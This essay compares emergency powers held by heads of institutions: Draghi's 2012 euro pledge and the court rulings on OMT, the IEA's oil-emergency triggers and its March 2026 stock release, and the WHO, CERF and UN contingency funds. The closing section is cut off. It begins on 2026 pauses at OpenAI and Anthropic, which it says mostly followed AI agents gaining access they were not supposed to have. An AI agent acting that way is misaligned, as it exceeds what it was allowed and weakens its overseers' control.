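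Weidmann was unimpressed by the market reaction. In an interview published as Weidmann (2012), *There is no point in trying to dress up the facts*, he said nobody disputed that a central bank could move yields for a time by announcing purchases. His main objection was that only parliaments may spread risks among taxpayers of different countries. If a country defaulted on bonds that the ECB system held, the national central banks would share the loss, and taxpayers across the euro area would ultimately bear it. In a statement on the day of the vote, carried by the news agency MNI, the Bundesbank said he regarded such purchases as "tantamount to financing governments by printing banknotes".

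### Ratification after markets had moved

The speech changed the likely effect of a refusal by the Council to buy bonds. Before 26 July, a refusal would have left matters as they were. Afterwards, investors priced Spanish and Italian bonds on the assumption that the ECB would act. If the Council had then refused, they would have concluded that no help was coming and that the President could not speak for his own bank. Yields might well have risen above their July levels, and the Council would have caused the crisis it was meeting to prevent. Investors' disappointment on 2 August, when Draghi had few details to offer, hinted at this risk.

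This made the Council's position harder than that of the Security Council in 1960, which could still have recalled or redirected Hammarskjöld's troops after he had chosen them. Member states can halve a military force and keep the rest, but a promise to markets may lose most of its value if the body behind it visibly hesitates.

It is less clear that this pressure decided the vote. Reuters reported that about half a dozen Council members sympathized with Weidmann, yet all of them voted for the programme. They may have felt trapped, but Weidmann, who had every reason to say so, said instead that most of them thought a careful design could meet his concerns. They also used the weeks after the speech to bargain. Jörg Asmussen, the German member of the Executive Board, publicly insisted on a role for the IMF, which narrowed Draghi's options. The speech seems to have left the Council free to set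 the programme's terms but not to reject it.

Weidmann also denied that the financial system would have collapsed without OMT, since several euro countries had previously coped with average yields of 7% or more. He may have been right that countries can generally cope with high yields, but those countries had not had to borrow just after their central bank had disowned its President's promise to support them.

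Success can tempt a head to announce policy without prior agreement again. In 2014 Draghi said that new measures would return the ECB's balance sheet to its 2012 size, and markets welcomed the statement. The think tank Bruegel relayed reports that the Council had not agreed to this beforehand and that some members planned to complain about his management style. Central bankers had similar worries about a speech he gave in Amsterdam that April, which outlined the case for a much larger programme of bond purchases.

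### "Within our mandate"

Draghi answered the charge that he had overreached by saying that he had promised only what the law allowed. He told reporters that the London speech contained the words "within our mandate" "at least three, four, even five times". The published text has the exact phrase only twice and a close variant once, but one of these comes directly before the promise. On this reading, he never asked the Council to approve anything unlawful, and anyone who thought OMT went too far could go to court.

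The qualification had legal value because it left the limits of the ECB's powers unchanged, but it did less to restrain the ECB in the short run. The EU treaties make price stability the ECB's main task but leave open whether that includes keeping every country in the euro. Draghi thought it did, to the extent that fear of a break-up disrupted monetary policy. Weidmann replied that only democratically elected bodies could decide which countries used the currency. The Council had to settle this for itself in the summer of 2012, when investors had already bet on its answer.

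Article 123 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the ECB from buying bonds directly from the governments that issue them. Draghi relied on the fact that the article does not mention purchases from investors, which the ECB's statute lists among its normal tools. His critics answered that the distinction means little if banks buy new bonds only to sell them to the ECB the next day.

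### The German court asks the EU Court

Thousands of German citizens, including the Bavarian politician Peter Gauweiler, filed complaints with Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court holds that Germany gave the EU only the powers listed in the treaties, and that an EU act which clearly exceeds them has no force in Germany. It could not annul an ECB programme, but it could forbid the Bundesbank to take part.

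The Bundesbank (2012) sent the judges a 29-page opinion that December, which focused on bond purchases and the risk of losses for the German federal budget. Weidmann took the complainants' side in the proceedings, although he was a member of the body that had approved the programme.

In January 2014, the German judges voted six to two to refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the first time their court had done so. They thought OMT probably exceeded the ECB's powers because it picked out particular countries and depended on their reform programmes, which made it look like economic policy, a matter for governments. They also suspected that it evaded the ban on direct lending. The judges therefore counted against the programme the same conditions that had persuaded most of the Council to support it, although without them it would have looked even more like a gift to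 indebted governments. They indicated that they could accept a more limited version.

### Gauweiler and the proportionality test

The EU Court upheld OMT on 16 June 2015, in *Gauweiler and Others v Deutscher Bundestag*. It ruled even though the ECB had announced the programme only in a press release and had bought no bonds under it.

The Court of Justice first found that OMT was monetary policy. The programme aimed to make the ECB's interest rate decisions take effect across the whole euro area, and it used a tool that the ECB's statute provides. It might also help to keep the euro together, but an indirect effect on economic policy did not make it an economic policy measure.

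The Court then asked whether the measure was proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim and no more extensive than necessary. It applied this test leniently because economists disagree about monetary policy. The judges asked only whether the ECB had examined the relevant facts carefully and impartially, given adequate reasons and avoided any obvious error. They accepted the ECB's view that fear of a break-up was distorting bond yields. They also accepted the scale of the programme, because the ECB would buy only short-term bonds from countries in a rescue programme and would stop once the purchases had worked.

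The judges also noted that nobody had disputed the ECB's claim that the announcement alone had achieved its aim. Such reasoning favours a head whose gamble succeeds. If yields had kept rising in the autumn of 2012, the ECB would have had to defend the same decision with much weaker evidence.

The Court agreed with the critics that buying bonds from investors could amount to the direct lending that was banned. A bank that was certain the ECB would buy a new bond from it would merely be passing the ECB's money to the government. The ECB therefore had to keep investors uncertain by waiting for some time after each issue and not announcing its purchases in advance.

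### The German court accepts, with conditions

After the EU Court's 2015 ruling, which Bloomberg Markets treats as the end of the case, the German court still had to decide what the Bundesbank could do. It dismissed the complaints on 21 June 2016. The judges had serious doubts about how readily the EU Court had accepted the ECB's account of its aims, but they found that OMT, as the EU Court had interpreted it, did not clearly exceed the ECB's powers. They listed conditions for the Bundesbank's participation, some stricter than anything the ECB had announced.

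| Issue | ECB's terms, 2012 | EU Court, 2015 | German court, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | No limit set in advance | No need to announce a limit, because the terms already restricted which bonds qualified | Limited from the outset |
| Timing | No waiting period mentioned | A minimum period between a bond's issue and its purchase | The same |
| Advance notice | Details published after purchases | No announcement beforehand | The same |
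| Holding bonds | No rule mentioned | The ECB may hold them until they mature | Only in exceptional cases |

Investors had relied above all on OMT purchases being unlimited. The ECB had conceded during the German proceedings that the programme had some limits, and the restriction to short-term bonds did cap how much it could buy. It is unknown whether the German conditions would have weakened OMT in a crisis, because the ECB had still not used it.

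### The 2020 judgment against a different programme

In January 2015 the ECB committed to buying bonds on a large scale to raise inflation, which had fallen too low. The purchases reached about €2.6 trillion by the end of 2018. They covered the whole euro area and did not require governments to adopt a reform programme. Germans challenged the government bond purchases, and the EU Court upheld them in December 2018 in the *Weiss* case.

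On 5 May 2020 the German court refused to follow that ruling. By seven votes to one, it held that the EU Court's review of proportionality was so weak as to be incomprehensible, and that both the EU Court and the ECB had exceeded their powers. It objected that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed its inflation target against the programme's side effects on savers, house prices, public debt and failing companies. In *Gauweiler* the EU Court had asked whether the ECB had gone further than it needed to, and the German judges also wanted to know whether the benefits justified the harm. They did not find that the ECB had broken the ban on financing governments.

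The German court gave the ECB's Council three months to show in a new decision that it had done this weighing. If it did not, the Bundesbank would have to stop buying bonds under the programme and, over time, sell those it held. The judges said their ruling did not concern the separate programme the ECB had started that March in response to COVID-19.

The ECB maintained that it answered only to the EU Court and did not reply directly to the German judges. At its June meeting, the Council discussed the costs and benefits of its bond purchases and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank pass confidential documents to the German government and parliament. The finance minister said he was satisfied, and on 2 July the Bundestag voted by a large majority that the ECB had met the court's requirements. The Bundesbank continued to buy bonds. In 2021 the German court rejected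 an attempt to enforce its judgment further.

Weidmann had said in 2012 that only parliaments could spread such risks among taxpayers. The Bundestag had now voted on the ECB's reasons for its bond purchases, but more than five years after the purchases began. If it had refused, Germany's central bank would have had to leave the programme and begin selling its bonds during a pandemic. Bundestag members therefore had even less practical freedom than the ECB's Council had in August 2012, when the ECB had bought no bonds under the pledge.

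The dispute over which court had final authority took longer to settle. Three days after the German judgment, the EU Court stated that it alone could declare an act of an EU institution unlawful. In June 2021 the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany for breaching EU law. It closed them that December, after the German government formally recognized the primacy of EU law and promised to use all available means to avoid another such ruling. It is unclear what those means could be, since the government cannot give orders to the Constitutional Court.

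## The IEA's pre-agreed triggers and the oil stock release of March 2026

In 1974, shortly after Arab producers stopped oil exports to the United States and the Netherlands, sixteen governments founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and agreed in advance how to handle an oil emergency. If their combined oil supplies fell by 7%, they would all cut consumption and share what was left, unless a large majority voted to stop the process. In March 2026, when war largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the agency's members released a record amount of oil by a different procedure, which needed every government's agreement.

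The IEA now has 32 member countries, which make decisions through a Governing Board. The Board also appoints the agency's head, the Executive Director. The agency owns no oil, so the Executive Director cannot release any himself.

### What governments accepted in advance

The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, which Likumi.lv reproduces as amended in 2022, requires each country to hold emergency oil reserves. The requirement began at 60 days of net oil imports and later rose to 90. Governments can hold the oil themselves or require companies to do so. Canada, Mexico and Norway are exempt because they export more oil than they import, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. Every member must also have a plan ready for reducing consumption, with measures that could range from public appeals to fuel rationing.

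The treaty sets three triggers, each measured against average daily consumption over an earlier period of four quarters:

- If the group loses at least 7% of its supplies, each country must cut its consumption by 7%, and the members share the available oil.
- If the group loses at least 12%, each country must cut its consumption by 10%, and the members again share the oil.
- If a supply loss reduces one country's consumption by more than 7%, that country bears the first 7% and the others make up the rest.

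The single-country rule would have suited the embargo of 1973, when producers singled out particular states. Under it, the target of a new embargo would have a right to oil from its allies instead of having to ask for it as a favour. Every trigger can apply before a loss occurs, provided that a country or the group "can reasonably be expected" to suffer it.

### From a finding to rationing

The secretariat starts the process. It "shall make a finding" when supplies have fallen far enough or are likely to, and must consult oil companies before doing so. The treaty then sets a series of deadlines for member states.

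| Step | Latest time after the finding |
|---|---|
| Management Committee (senior officials from every member) meets to check the data | 2 days |
| Committee reports to the Governing Board | 4 days |
| Board meets | 6 days |
| Board's last chance to stop, limit or postpone the measures | 8 days |
| Countries put the measures into effect | 23 days |

The measures go ahead unless the Board votes to stop them by a special majority. Each of the 30 countries in the treaty's voting table has three general votes, for a total of 90. Another 100 votes are allocated by oil consumption, including 42 for the United States and 14 for Japan. Stopping the group-wide measures requires 60% of all 190 votes and at least 68 of the general votes, so at least 23 countries must vote to stop them.

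Eight countries could therefore prevent all the others from stopping the measures, even if they were eight of the smallest consumers. The United States alone could neither stop the measures nor prevent the others from stopping them. Help for a single country is even harder to stop. Doing so takes 81 general votes, or 27 countries, so the country in trouble would need only three allies. The 2022 table omits Latvia and Norway, which are members, so the present figures may differ slightly.

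Any country may ask the secretariat to find that the conditions for emergency measures are met. If the secretariat makes no such finding within 72 hours, the request goes to the Management Committee and then the Board, and the measures start only if a majority of the Board finds that the conditions are met. Once the measures are in force, a finding that supplies have recovered ends them unless a special majority votes to keep them.

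### An example with numbers

Suppose the group normally uses 50 million barrels of oil a day and loses 5 million, or 10%. The loss is between the 7% and 12% thresholds, so each country must cut its consumption by 7%, and the group may use 46.5 million barrels a day. Only 45 million are available, so the other 1.5 million must come from emergency reserves. Each country's share of that depends on its share of the group's total reserve commitment.

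Now take a country that accounts for a tenth of both the group's consumption and its reserve commitments:

- It normally uses 5 million barrels a day and may now use 4.65 million.
- It must take 0.15 million of that from its own reserves.
- It therefore has a right to 4.5 million from production and imports.

If its production and imports total only 4.2 million, the other members must supply another 0.3 million. If they total 4.8 million, it must give up 0.3 million.

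The thresholds also create sudden jumps in what the treaty requires. If the group lost 3.4 million barrels a day, the treaty would require nothing. At a loss of 5.9 million, consumers such as drivers and factories would give up 3.5 million and reserves would provide 2.4 million. Losing another 100,000 barrels a day would take the group to the 12% line, where consumers would have to give up 5 million and reserves would provide only 1 million.

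### Why practice took another road

The sharing system appears never to have operated in a real emergency. The IEA lists six collective actions since 1974: in 1991, in 2005 after hurricanes in the Gulf of Mexico, in 2011 during the Libyan civil war, twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in 2026. It describes none of them as an allocation of oil under the treaty.

Doubts about the trigger were already common in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. During the crisis, the Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* called the 7% threshold arbitrary and "too loosely measured". It predicted that Japan and Germany would probably refuse to share oil if the agency asked them to. It also criticized the agency for delaying when the United States had already moved to sell some of its own reserves.

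The members instead prepared a contingency plan, which they activated on 17 January 1991 as the American-led attack on Iraq began. Under the plan they offered the market 2.5 million barrels a day, about 2.1 million of them from stocks, according to an IEA factsheet of 2005. In 1995 the Board decided that in future disruptions its members would consider a coordinated release of stocks before sharing any oil. The United States had asked for that decision, as the US government recorded in the Federal Register (1998).

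Under this looser practice, the secretariat assesses how much oil the market has lost and what other supplies could replace it. It then advises governments on whether to release stocks and, if so, how much. The agency expects these consultations to take a couple of days. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states, noted in 2022 that a release needs the Board's unanimous agreement. The treaty has the same rule for emergency measures it does not itself provide for. Each country is supposed to contribute in proportion to its oil consumption, but governments decide how and when to deliver their contributions.

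### Eleven days in March 2026

War began in the Middle East on 28 February 2026. About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March exports through the strait had fallen below 10% of their previous level, and producers around the Gulf were shutting wells because they had few other ways to ship their oil.

Executive Director Fatih Birol called an extraordinary meeting of member governments on 10 March. The next day all 32 agreed to make 400 million barrels available, the largest release in the agency's history (IEA, 2026). At the time, members held over 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stockpiles, and companies held another 600 million under government obligation. The release equalled only about 20 days of normal oil traffic through the strait.

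Japan decided to release oil before the members formally approved the joint action. This broke no rule, since governments control their own stocks and may also use them for domestic emergencies. Birol contributed by convening governments quickly and giving them a common figure, which required no emergency power over their oil.

The pledges soon exceeded the target. They totaled 426 million barrels in a later breakdown by the IEA (2026), with nearly three-fifths from the United States and Japan.

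| Country | Contribution (million barrels) |
|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 |
| Japan | 79.8 |
| Canada | 23.6 |
| South Korea | 22.5 |
| Germany | 19.5 |
| France | 14.6 |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 |
| Türkiye | 11.7 |
| Spain | 11.6 |
| Italy | 10.0 |
| Other members | About 46 |

Canada and Mexico promised extra production instead of stocks. Members in Asia and Oceania planned to make oil available immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas would start at the end of March, according to an IEA update (2026). The United States expected its deliveries to take about 120 days, Offshore Technology reported.

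### Slow deliveries and a dispute over 100 million barrels

Delivery took far longer than the decision. The members had released about 164 million barrels by mid-May, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*, and about 290 million by 21 July, according to Xinhua's *IEA warns of rising energy security risks amid Middle East tensions* (2026). The pace then dropped, and Yeni Şafak's *IEA chief says over 80% of emergency oil stocks already released* reported a total of only 325 million by 2 October.

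By then diesel was the main problem, because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries as well as disrupting tanker traffic. President Donald Trump threatened to ban American diesel exports unless other governments put more fuel on the market. On 2 October the G7 group of large industrial democracies agreed to release up to 100 million barrels of crude oil and diesel over four months.

It was unclear whether this was new oil. Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) reported that about 100 million barrels of the March pledges were still outstanding, and that JPMorgan analysts thought the G7 had mostly promised to deliver those sooner. EU governments took the same view. Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten* reported that Birol wrote to all members before the next Board meeting, asking those with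 unmet pledges to hurry and the rest to consider releasing more diesel.

On 15 October the Board agreed to complete the outstanding releases promptly, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible. It allowed for "national circumstances", according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The United States had pressed for a larger release but made no formal proposal at the meeting.

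In mid-November the agency reported that members had released 349 million barrels and planned to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027, which would bring the total to about 420 million. Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* put the planned pace at about twice that of September and October. More than half of the remaining oil would come from the American reserve and most of the rest from Germany and France.

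These plans came as the crude oil market was recovering. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported that the agency now expected world supply to exceed demand by about 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2026. The American reserve had fallen to its lowest level since 1982. Diesel was still scarce, which gave governments a reason to continue, but the case for releasing more crude had weakened.

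### Whether supplies had fallen by 7%

The disruption was easily large enough to raise the question. World oil supply in April was 95.1 million barrels a day, down 12.8 million, or almost 12%, from February, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA*. However, the treaty measures the loss to IEA members, which do not include China and India, both large buyers of Gulf oil.

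A rough calculation suggests that the members may well have passed the 7% threshold. The fall in traffic through Hormuz had cut off more than 18 million barrels of oil a day by 11 March. A group that uses 50 million barrels a day would reach the threshold if it had been buying about a fifth of the missing oil and could not replace it. Japan and South Korea depend heavily on the Gulf, so this is plausible. But some Gulf oil soon took other routes, and exporters such as the United States and Brazil sold more. Only the secretariat had the detailed figures needed to determine whether the members had passed the threshold, and the agency did not mention a finding or the threshold in its announcement of 11 March.

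If the members had crossed the threshold, or could reasonably expect to, the treaty required the secretariat to make a finding. A finding on 2 March would have led to confirmation by 10 March and cuts in consumption by 25 March. The members in fact agreed to release stocks on 11 March, and oil began to flow over the following weeks. The automatic route would therefore have saved little time, unless the committees had met well before their deadlines.

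The treaty's procedure would also have required much more of governments. They would have had to make citizens and businesses use 7% less oil, and some would have had to give up oil to others. A stock release required nothing of consumers and could lower prices for everyone. Since 1995 the members' policy had been to consider a stock release first, and in March 2026 no government objected. The agency has not publicly explained why it did not use the treaty's procedure, but these reasons are probably enough to explain the choice.

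### What a trigger gains and loses

The looser procedure worked well in March 2026, but it depended on unanimity. A single government could have blocked the release by voting against it, whereas under the treaty's procedure it would have needed at least 22 others to join it. A trigger is therefore most valuable when governments disagree about whether to act, and the members have not yet faced a large oil crisis in which some of them openly refused.

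An agreed formula also reduces bargaining over shares. The treaty specifies how much oil each country must save and draw from reserves, and how much it receives. In October 2026, by contrast, governments could not agree whether 100 million barrels were an addition to their earlier promise. Under the formula, they would still have argued about data, such as the secretariat's estimate of the loss, but not about what they had promised.

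The 7% threshold's main weakness is that it measures the wrong thing in many oil crises. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* argued that a buyer who loses one supplier will bid for oil from another. Prices rise, consumption falls and the shortage spreads through the market, so a very costly disruption might never appear as a 7% loss to any one country. The diesel shortage of late 2026 exposed another gap. The treaty converts imported fuels into crude oil equivalent and adds them up, so a surplus of crude could hide a severe shortage of diesel.

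The treaty's voting weights, which apply when the Board votes on stopping the measures, can also go out of date. The Board must review them every year but can change them only unanimously. In the 2022 table, South Korea and Austria each had one consumption vote, yet in 2026 South Korea pledged more than nine times as much oil as Austria. A percentage threshold, by contrast, adjusts automatically as consumption grows.

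Governments could also try to manipulate a trigger. The secretariat relies on them for data from oil companies, and a country that exaggerated its loss could claim more oil from the others. The treaty reduces this incentive by making a country that invokes the single-country rule bear the first 7% itself, and the Management Committee reviews the data. Since the system has apparently never run, nobody knows how well either safeguard would work.

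The most serious difficulty is that governments are reluctant to be bound when the emergency comes. They can avoid the treaty's measures without a special majority if the secretariat never makes a finding and no majority insists on one. The Executive Director has good reasons not to make a finding, because the Board appoints him and he would need governments' cooperation to carry out any rationing. The IEA's threshold is a number, like the shipping tonnage in the 1960 maritime case, but no court is in place to apply it, and the treaty sets no penalty for ignoring it.

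Unlike a WHO emergency declaration, an IEA finding could oblige some thirty governments to restrict their citizens' use of oil, which may be why the agency's secretariat has not used this power. The duty to hold stocks has been far more useful. Governments had bought and stored the oil long before the war, so when Birol convened them in March, they only had to agree to release it.

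## Emergency funds that heads can release without prior approval

Governments can set money aside for emergencies, as the IEA's members do with oil, but an official of the organization can release the money without convening anyone. Donors pay into these funds before a crisis. The rules specify who may release the money, how much that person may release alone, and what it may pay for. The organization reports on the spending afterwards, and donors refill the fund.

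The WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies and the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) follow this design. The UN General Assembly also passes a yearly resolution on "unforeseen and extraordinary expenses", which sets ceilings and requires reporting but provides no money. The resolution lets the Secretary-General commit the UN to spending that member states will pay for later.

| | WHO contingency fund | CERF | UN unforeseen-expenses resolution |
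|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act alone | Senior officials of the emergencies programme | The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator | The Secretary-General |
| Ceiling | $50,000 for minor or new events, none for graded emergencies | Normally $30 million for a sudden emergency | $8 million a year for peace and security |
| Source of money | Voluntary contributions | Voluntary contributions | Member states' compulsory contributions |
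| Report afterwards | Yearly, to the World Health Assembly | Yearly, to the General Assembly | To an advisory committee and the General Assembly |

### The WHO's contingency fund

During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, the WHO's Executive Board asked for options for a fund. The Director-General set them out in *2014 Ebola virus disease outbreak and follow-up to the special session* (2015). In the negotiations that followed, Egypt wanted to call the fund "revolving" and Finland wanted to merge two existing WHO funds into it, according to a draft decision published by WHO. The World Health Assembly created the fund on 26 May 2015. It began as a two-year pilot with a target of $100 million, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly gives WHO green light to reform emergency and response* (2015). A senior WHO official said at the time that the organization needed to be able to use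 it "at the discretion of the DG", Business Standard reported.

The Director-General has since delegated much of that discretion. Under the rules in WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies*, the approval needed depends on the amount and on whether the WHO has graded the event on its internal scale of emergencies:

- For an ungraded event, staff can request up to $50,000.
- For a graded event, the Assistant Director-General for emergency response, or a delegate, can approve up to $500,000. The WHO aims to release this money within 24 hours.
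- Above $500,000, the Executive Director of the emergencies programme must approve the request, which can take longer. The rules set no maximum.

The money can buy supplies, pay temporary staff or go directly to a government, but it cannot cover the emergencies programme's ongoing costs. It is for the first three months of a response, or six in exceptional cases. The Executive Director can restart the three months if a new assessment confirms that the emergency has become much worse. The time limit is fairly loose, because the official who approves the largest releases can also extend the period for making them.

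WHO can use the fund quickly. On 2 May 2026 the United Kingdom told it about an unknown respiratory disease, later identified as hantavirus, on a cruise ship. WHO's *Allocations* lists a release of $50,000 on the same day for an "undiagnosed respiratory illness" in Cape Verde, apparently the same event. The extra approval for large sums need not cause much delay either. The biggest release of 2025, $5 million for the Myanmar earthquake, came a day after it struck.

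The WHO released $51.5 million from the fund in 2024 and $29.6 million in 2025. It released just over $10 million for 12 emergencies in the first half of 2026, according to the WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026).

### The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund

CERF is much larger. The General Assembly set it up in 1991 to make loans to UN agencies and added grants in 2005. The Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's most senior humanitarian official, manages it on the Secretary-General's behalf. Since 2016 its annual funding target has been $1 billion, which donors have never met. Only UN agencies can apply. The money is split between sudden emergencies and long-running crises that donors have neglected.

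On 22 May 2026 the Coordinator, Tom Fletcher, announced about $60 million from CERF for the Ebola outbreak, as reported in The Citizen's *UN sends emergency funds and staff to tackle Congo Ebola crisis* (2026). This was twice the normal ceiling for one emergency, although it covered several countries. GhanaWeb's *UN allocates $60 million to contain ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026) gave the amount as "up to" $60 million. An upper limit let Fletcher announce a large sum at once and release it in parts. In June he released $4 million of it for Uganda, according to New Kerala's *UN Allocates $4M for Uganda Ebola Response Amid Growing Crisis* (2026).

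Fletcher could also release money before Ebola reached a country. Radio Tamazuj's *UN releases $8 million for Ebola readiness in South Sudan, Burundi* reported that he approved the money to prepare both countries. Burundi had found no cases. A donor government might hesitate to pay before an outbreak, but this money was already in the fund.

### The Secretary-General's spending tiers

The Assembly's resolution on unforeseen expenses takes a different approach, with larger commitments needing the agreement of more people. The draft text in UN General Assembly's *Unforeseen and extraordinary expenses for 2025* (2024) sets three tiers:

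1. The Secretary-General alone can commit up to $8 million in the year for spending that he certifies relates to peace and security. He can commit another $500,000 for security measures.
2. Beyond those amounts, he needs the prior agreement of the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a group of experts whom the Assembly elects.
3. If a single Security Council decision requires him to commit more than $10 million for peace and security, the matter must go to the Assembly. If the Assembly is not meeting, he must convene it.

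If the Security Council asks for an observer team that costs $5 million, the Secretary-General can commit the money himself. If the Council then requests a second team for $4 million, his total reaches $9 million, and he needs the committee's agreement for at least the last $1 million. A third request that costs $12 million goes to the Assembly, however much he has already spent. Peacekeeping operations also have a separate reserve fund with higher limits.

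The top tier applies only to commitments that follow from a Security Council decision. For other unforeseen expenses, the text requires the committee's agreement but sets no dollar limit. The Secretary-General must report every commitment to the committee and the Assembly afterwards and submit a supplementary budget request to cover it. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* noted that the Assembly adopted a new resolution for 2026 on 30 December 2025. That resolution may have changed the ceilings.

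Authority to spend is also less useful when the UN is short of cash. The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid contributions, Channel Africa (2026) reported. Even with full authority to commit $8 million, the Secretary-General could have struggled to find the cash.

### How the WHO paid for the first days of the Ebola response

Tedros announced the first release on 15 May 2026, two days before he declared an international emergency. It was $500,000, the most the WHO could approve by the faster route. On 19 May he told the World Health Assembly that he had approved another $3.4 million, for which he did not need its vote. This brought the total to $3.9 million.

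The WHO had followed the same pattern in the Congo's previous Ebola outbreak, releasing $500,000 on 3 September 2025 and $1.5 million five days later. A small first release lets staff start work while they find out how much more they need.

The $3.9 million was formally a loan. The WHO treats up to $50,000 for an event as a grant, but it expects to recover larger amounts in full from donors. The official who runs the response must therefore launch an appeal when requesting the money. CERF grants can repay some of the loan, because agencies can backdate a CERF project by up to six weeks. A CERF payment by 26 June could have covered what the WHO had spent since 15 May.

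The later requests to donors were far larger. On 5 June the WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, launched a six-month, $518 million plan (WHO, 2026). CP24's *WHO launches US$518 million plan to curb Africa Ebola outbreak* (2026) reported that donors had by then pledged $315.8 million to the response. The contingency fund had provided money before the plan existed, in an amount equal to less than 1% of the plan's cost.

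The WHO received less of this money than the pledges might suggest. By 14 July it had received about 40% of the $115 million in its own appeal, or roughly $46 million, according to Reuters' *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026). The disease had by then infected at least 1,926 people and killed 702. Repaying the contingency fund in full would have prepared it for a future emergency, but would have taken about a twelfth of the money received, leaving less for new work against Ebola.

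### Why an empty account is a simple limit

The limit on a contingency fund is much easier to apply than the legal test in the 1962 opinion on UN expenses, which depended on how judges read the organization's purposes. The WHO's fund entered 2026 with $19.5 million, according to *Grim Warning of Dwindling Funds for Emergencies as States Vote on Attacks* (Cullinan, 2026). By 18 May donors had added $5.9 million, as the WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* shows, and the WHO had released about $4.5 million for other emergencies. That left roughly $21 million for Ebola, apart from any repayments. Tedros could have spent all of it but not $100 million, however broadly he read his mandate.

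Collecting the money first also prevents disputes over payment like the one that followed the Congo operation of 1960. A government that objects to a release has already given its money, so it can only give less next time.

Donors' decisions to refill a fund are a poor substitute for a vote, although they can look like approval after the fact. Only 11 member states contributed to the WHO's fund in 2025, according to WHO's *Contingency fund for emergencies* (2026), and Norway gave almost half of the money. A government may also cut its contribution because of budget problems at home, even if it thinks the WHO spent the money well.

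A fund's limited balance constrains only acts that cost money. Tedros's emergency declaration and Draghi's promise to save the euro cost almost nothing. A limited balance also cannot prevent waste, so audits and rules on eligible purposes still matter.

### Spending first and hoping for repayment

Under its "no regrets" policy, the WHO would rather send too many people and too much money at the start of an emergency than send too little (WHO, 2024). Staff must still document and justify what they spend. The policy is sensible for outbreaks, because a few weeks' delay can do far more harm than buying supplies that go unused. But it makes the fund depend on donors to replace money the WHO has already spent.

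Contributions have not been enough to keep the WHO's emergency fund near its $100 million target. They fell from a peak of $80.0 million in 2022 to $22.0 million in 2024 and $10.6 million in 2025, according to WHO figures. Over 2024 and 2025, the WHO released about $81 million from the fund and received less than $33 million in contributions. Repayments from appeals covered part of the difference, but in July 2026 the WHO described the balance as "critically low".

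Contributions recovered somewhat in 2026, reaching $19.5 million by 16 November, including one small pledge, according to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)*. More than two-thirds of that came after the Ebola releases in May. The epidemic may have persuaded some donors to give, but Norway, the largest donor, had also given a large amount the year before. If donors mostly give after a crisis has made the news, the fund will have the least money when the next one begins.

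Earmarking makes this worse. WHO's *Contributions* explains that donors do not earmark their contributions to the fund, so the WHO can use them for any eligible emergency. But the repayments come from appeals for particular emergencies. The European Union set aside €5 million of its €15 million in humanitarian aid for the WHO's work on Ebola, according to the European Commission's *EU and WHO scale up action to respond to Ebola outbreak* (2026). That money could help repay the Ebola loans but not the $210,470 that the WHO released for cholera in Zambia in November. If an emergency attracts few donors, the fund may never recover the money released for it. CERF's grants for neglected crises partly address this.

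### The effect of the WHO's budget cuts

The Swiss health minister told the Assembly in May 2026 that the WHO's main budget had fallen by around 21%, or nearly $1 billion, and that the organization had cut hundreds of jobs. CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026) also reported that the United States, which had given notice that it was leaving the WHO, still owed about $260 million for 2024 and 2025. Members' unpaid dues totalled nearly $360 million at the end of 2025, according to UN Geneva's *WHO assembly opens under shadow of Ebola, hantavirus and funding cuts* (2026).

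The cuts did not directly reduce the contingency fund, which is separate from the main budget, but they left fewer people to use its money. The WHO's emergency director for the Eastern Mediterranean told the Assembly that her region had lost half its emergency workforce while it faced 44 active outbreaks. The fund can pay for temporary staff and for experts to come from elsewhere, but someone still has to notice an outbreak, assess it and request the money. If there are too few epidemiologists, a Director-General with $20 million may be able to release money faster than staff can spend it well.

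The cuts also create pressure to use emergency money for ordinary costs. At the end of 2023, before the latest cuts, the WHO's emergencies department was so short of cash that it needed emergency funds to pay salaries, Malay Mail (2024) reported, citing an independent oversight committee. The contingency fund's rules forbid that use, so the department that runs the fund cannot draw on it to cover such a shortfall.

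Tedros told the Assembly that the restructuring was complete and that the WHO had reached "a position of stability". The oversight committee was more worried. It recalled that the WHO had cut its emergency teams after the 2008 financial crisis and later struggled to respond to Ebola in West Africa, where more than 11,000 people died. The emergencies programme has a base budget of $918.5 million for 2026–27, almost fifty times what the contingency fund held at the start of 2026. Even a full contingency fund could replace only a small part of that budget.

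## Emergency pauses inside AI companies in 2026

The head of an AI company can stop its work within minutes and without government permission, because the company controls the computers and employs the people who use them. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work several times in 2026. Most of these pauses followed incidents in which AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, gained access they were not supposed to have.

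### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

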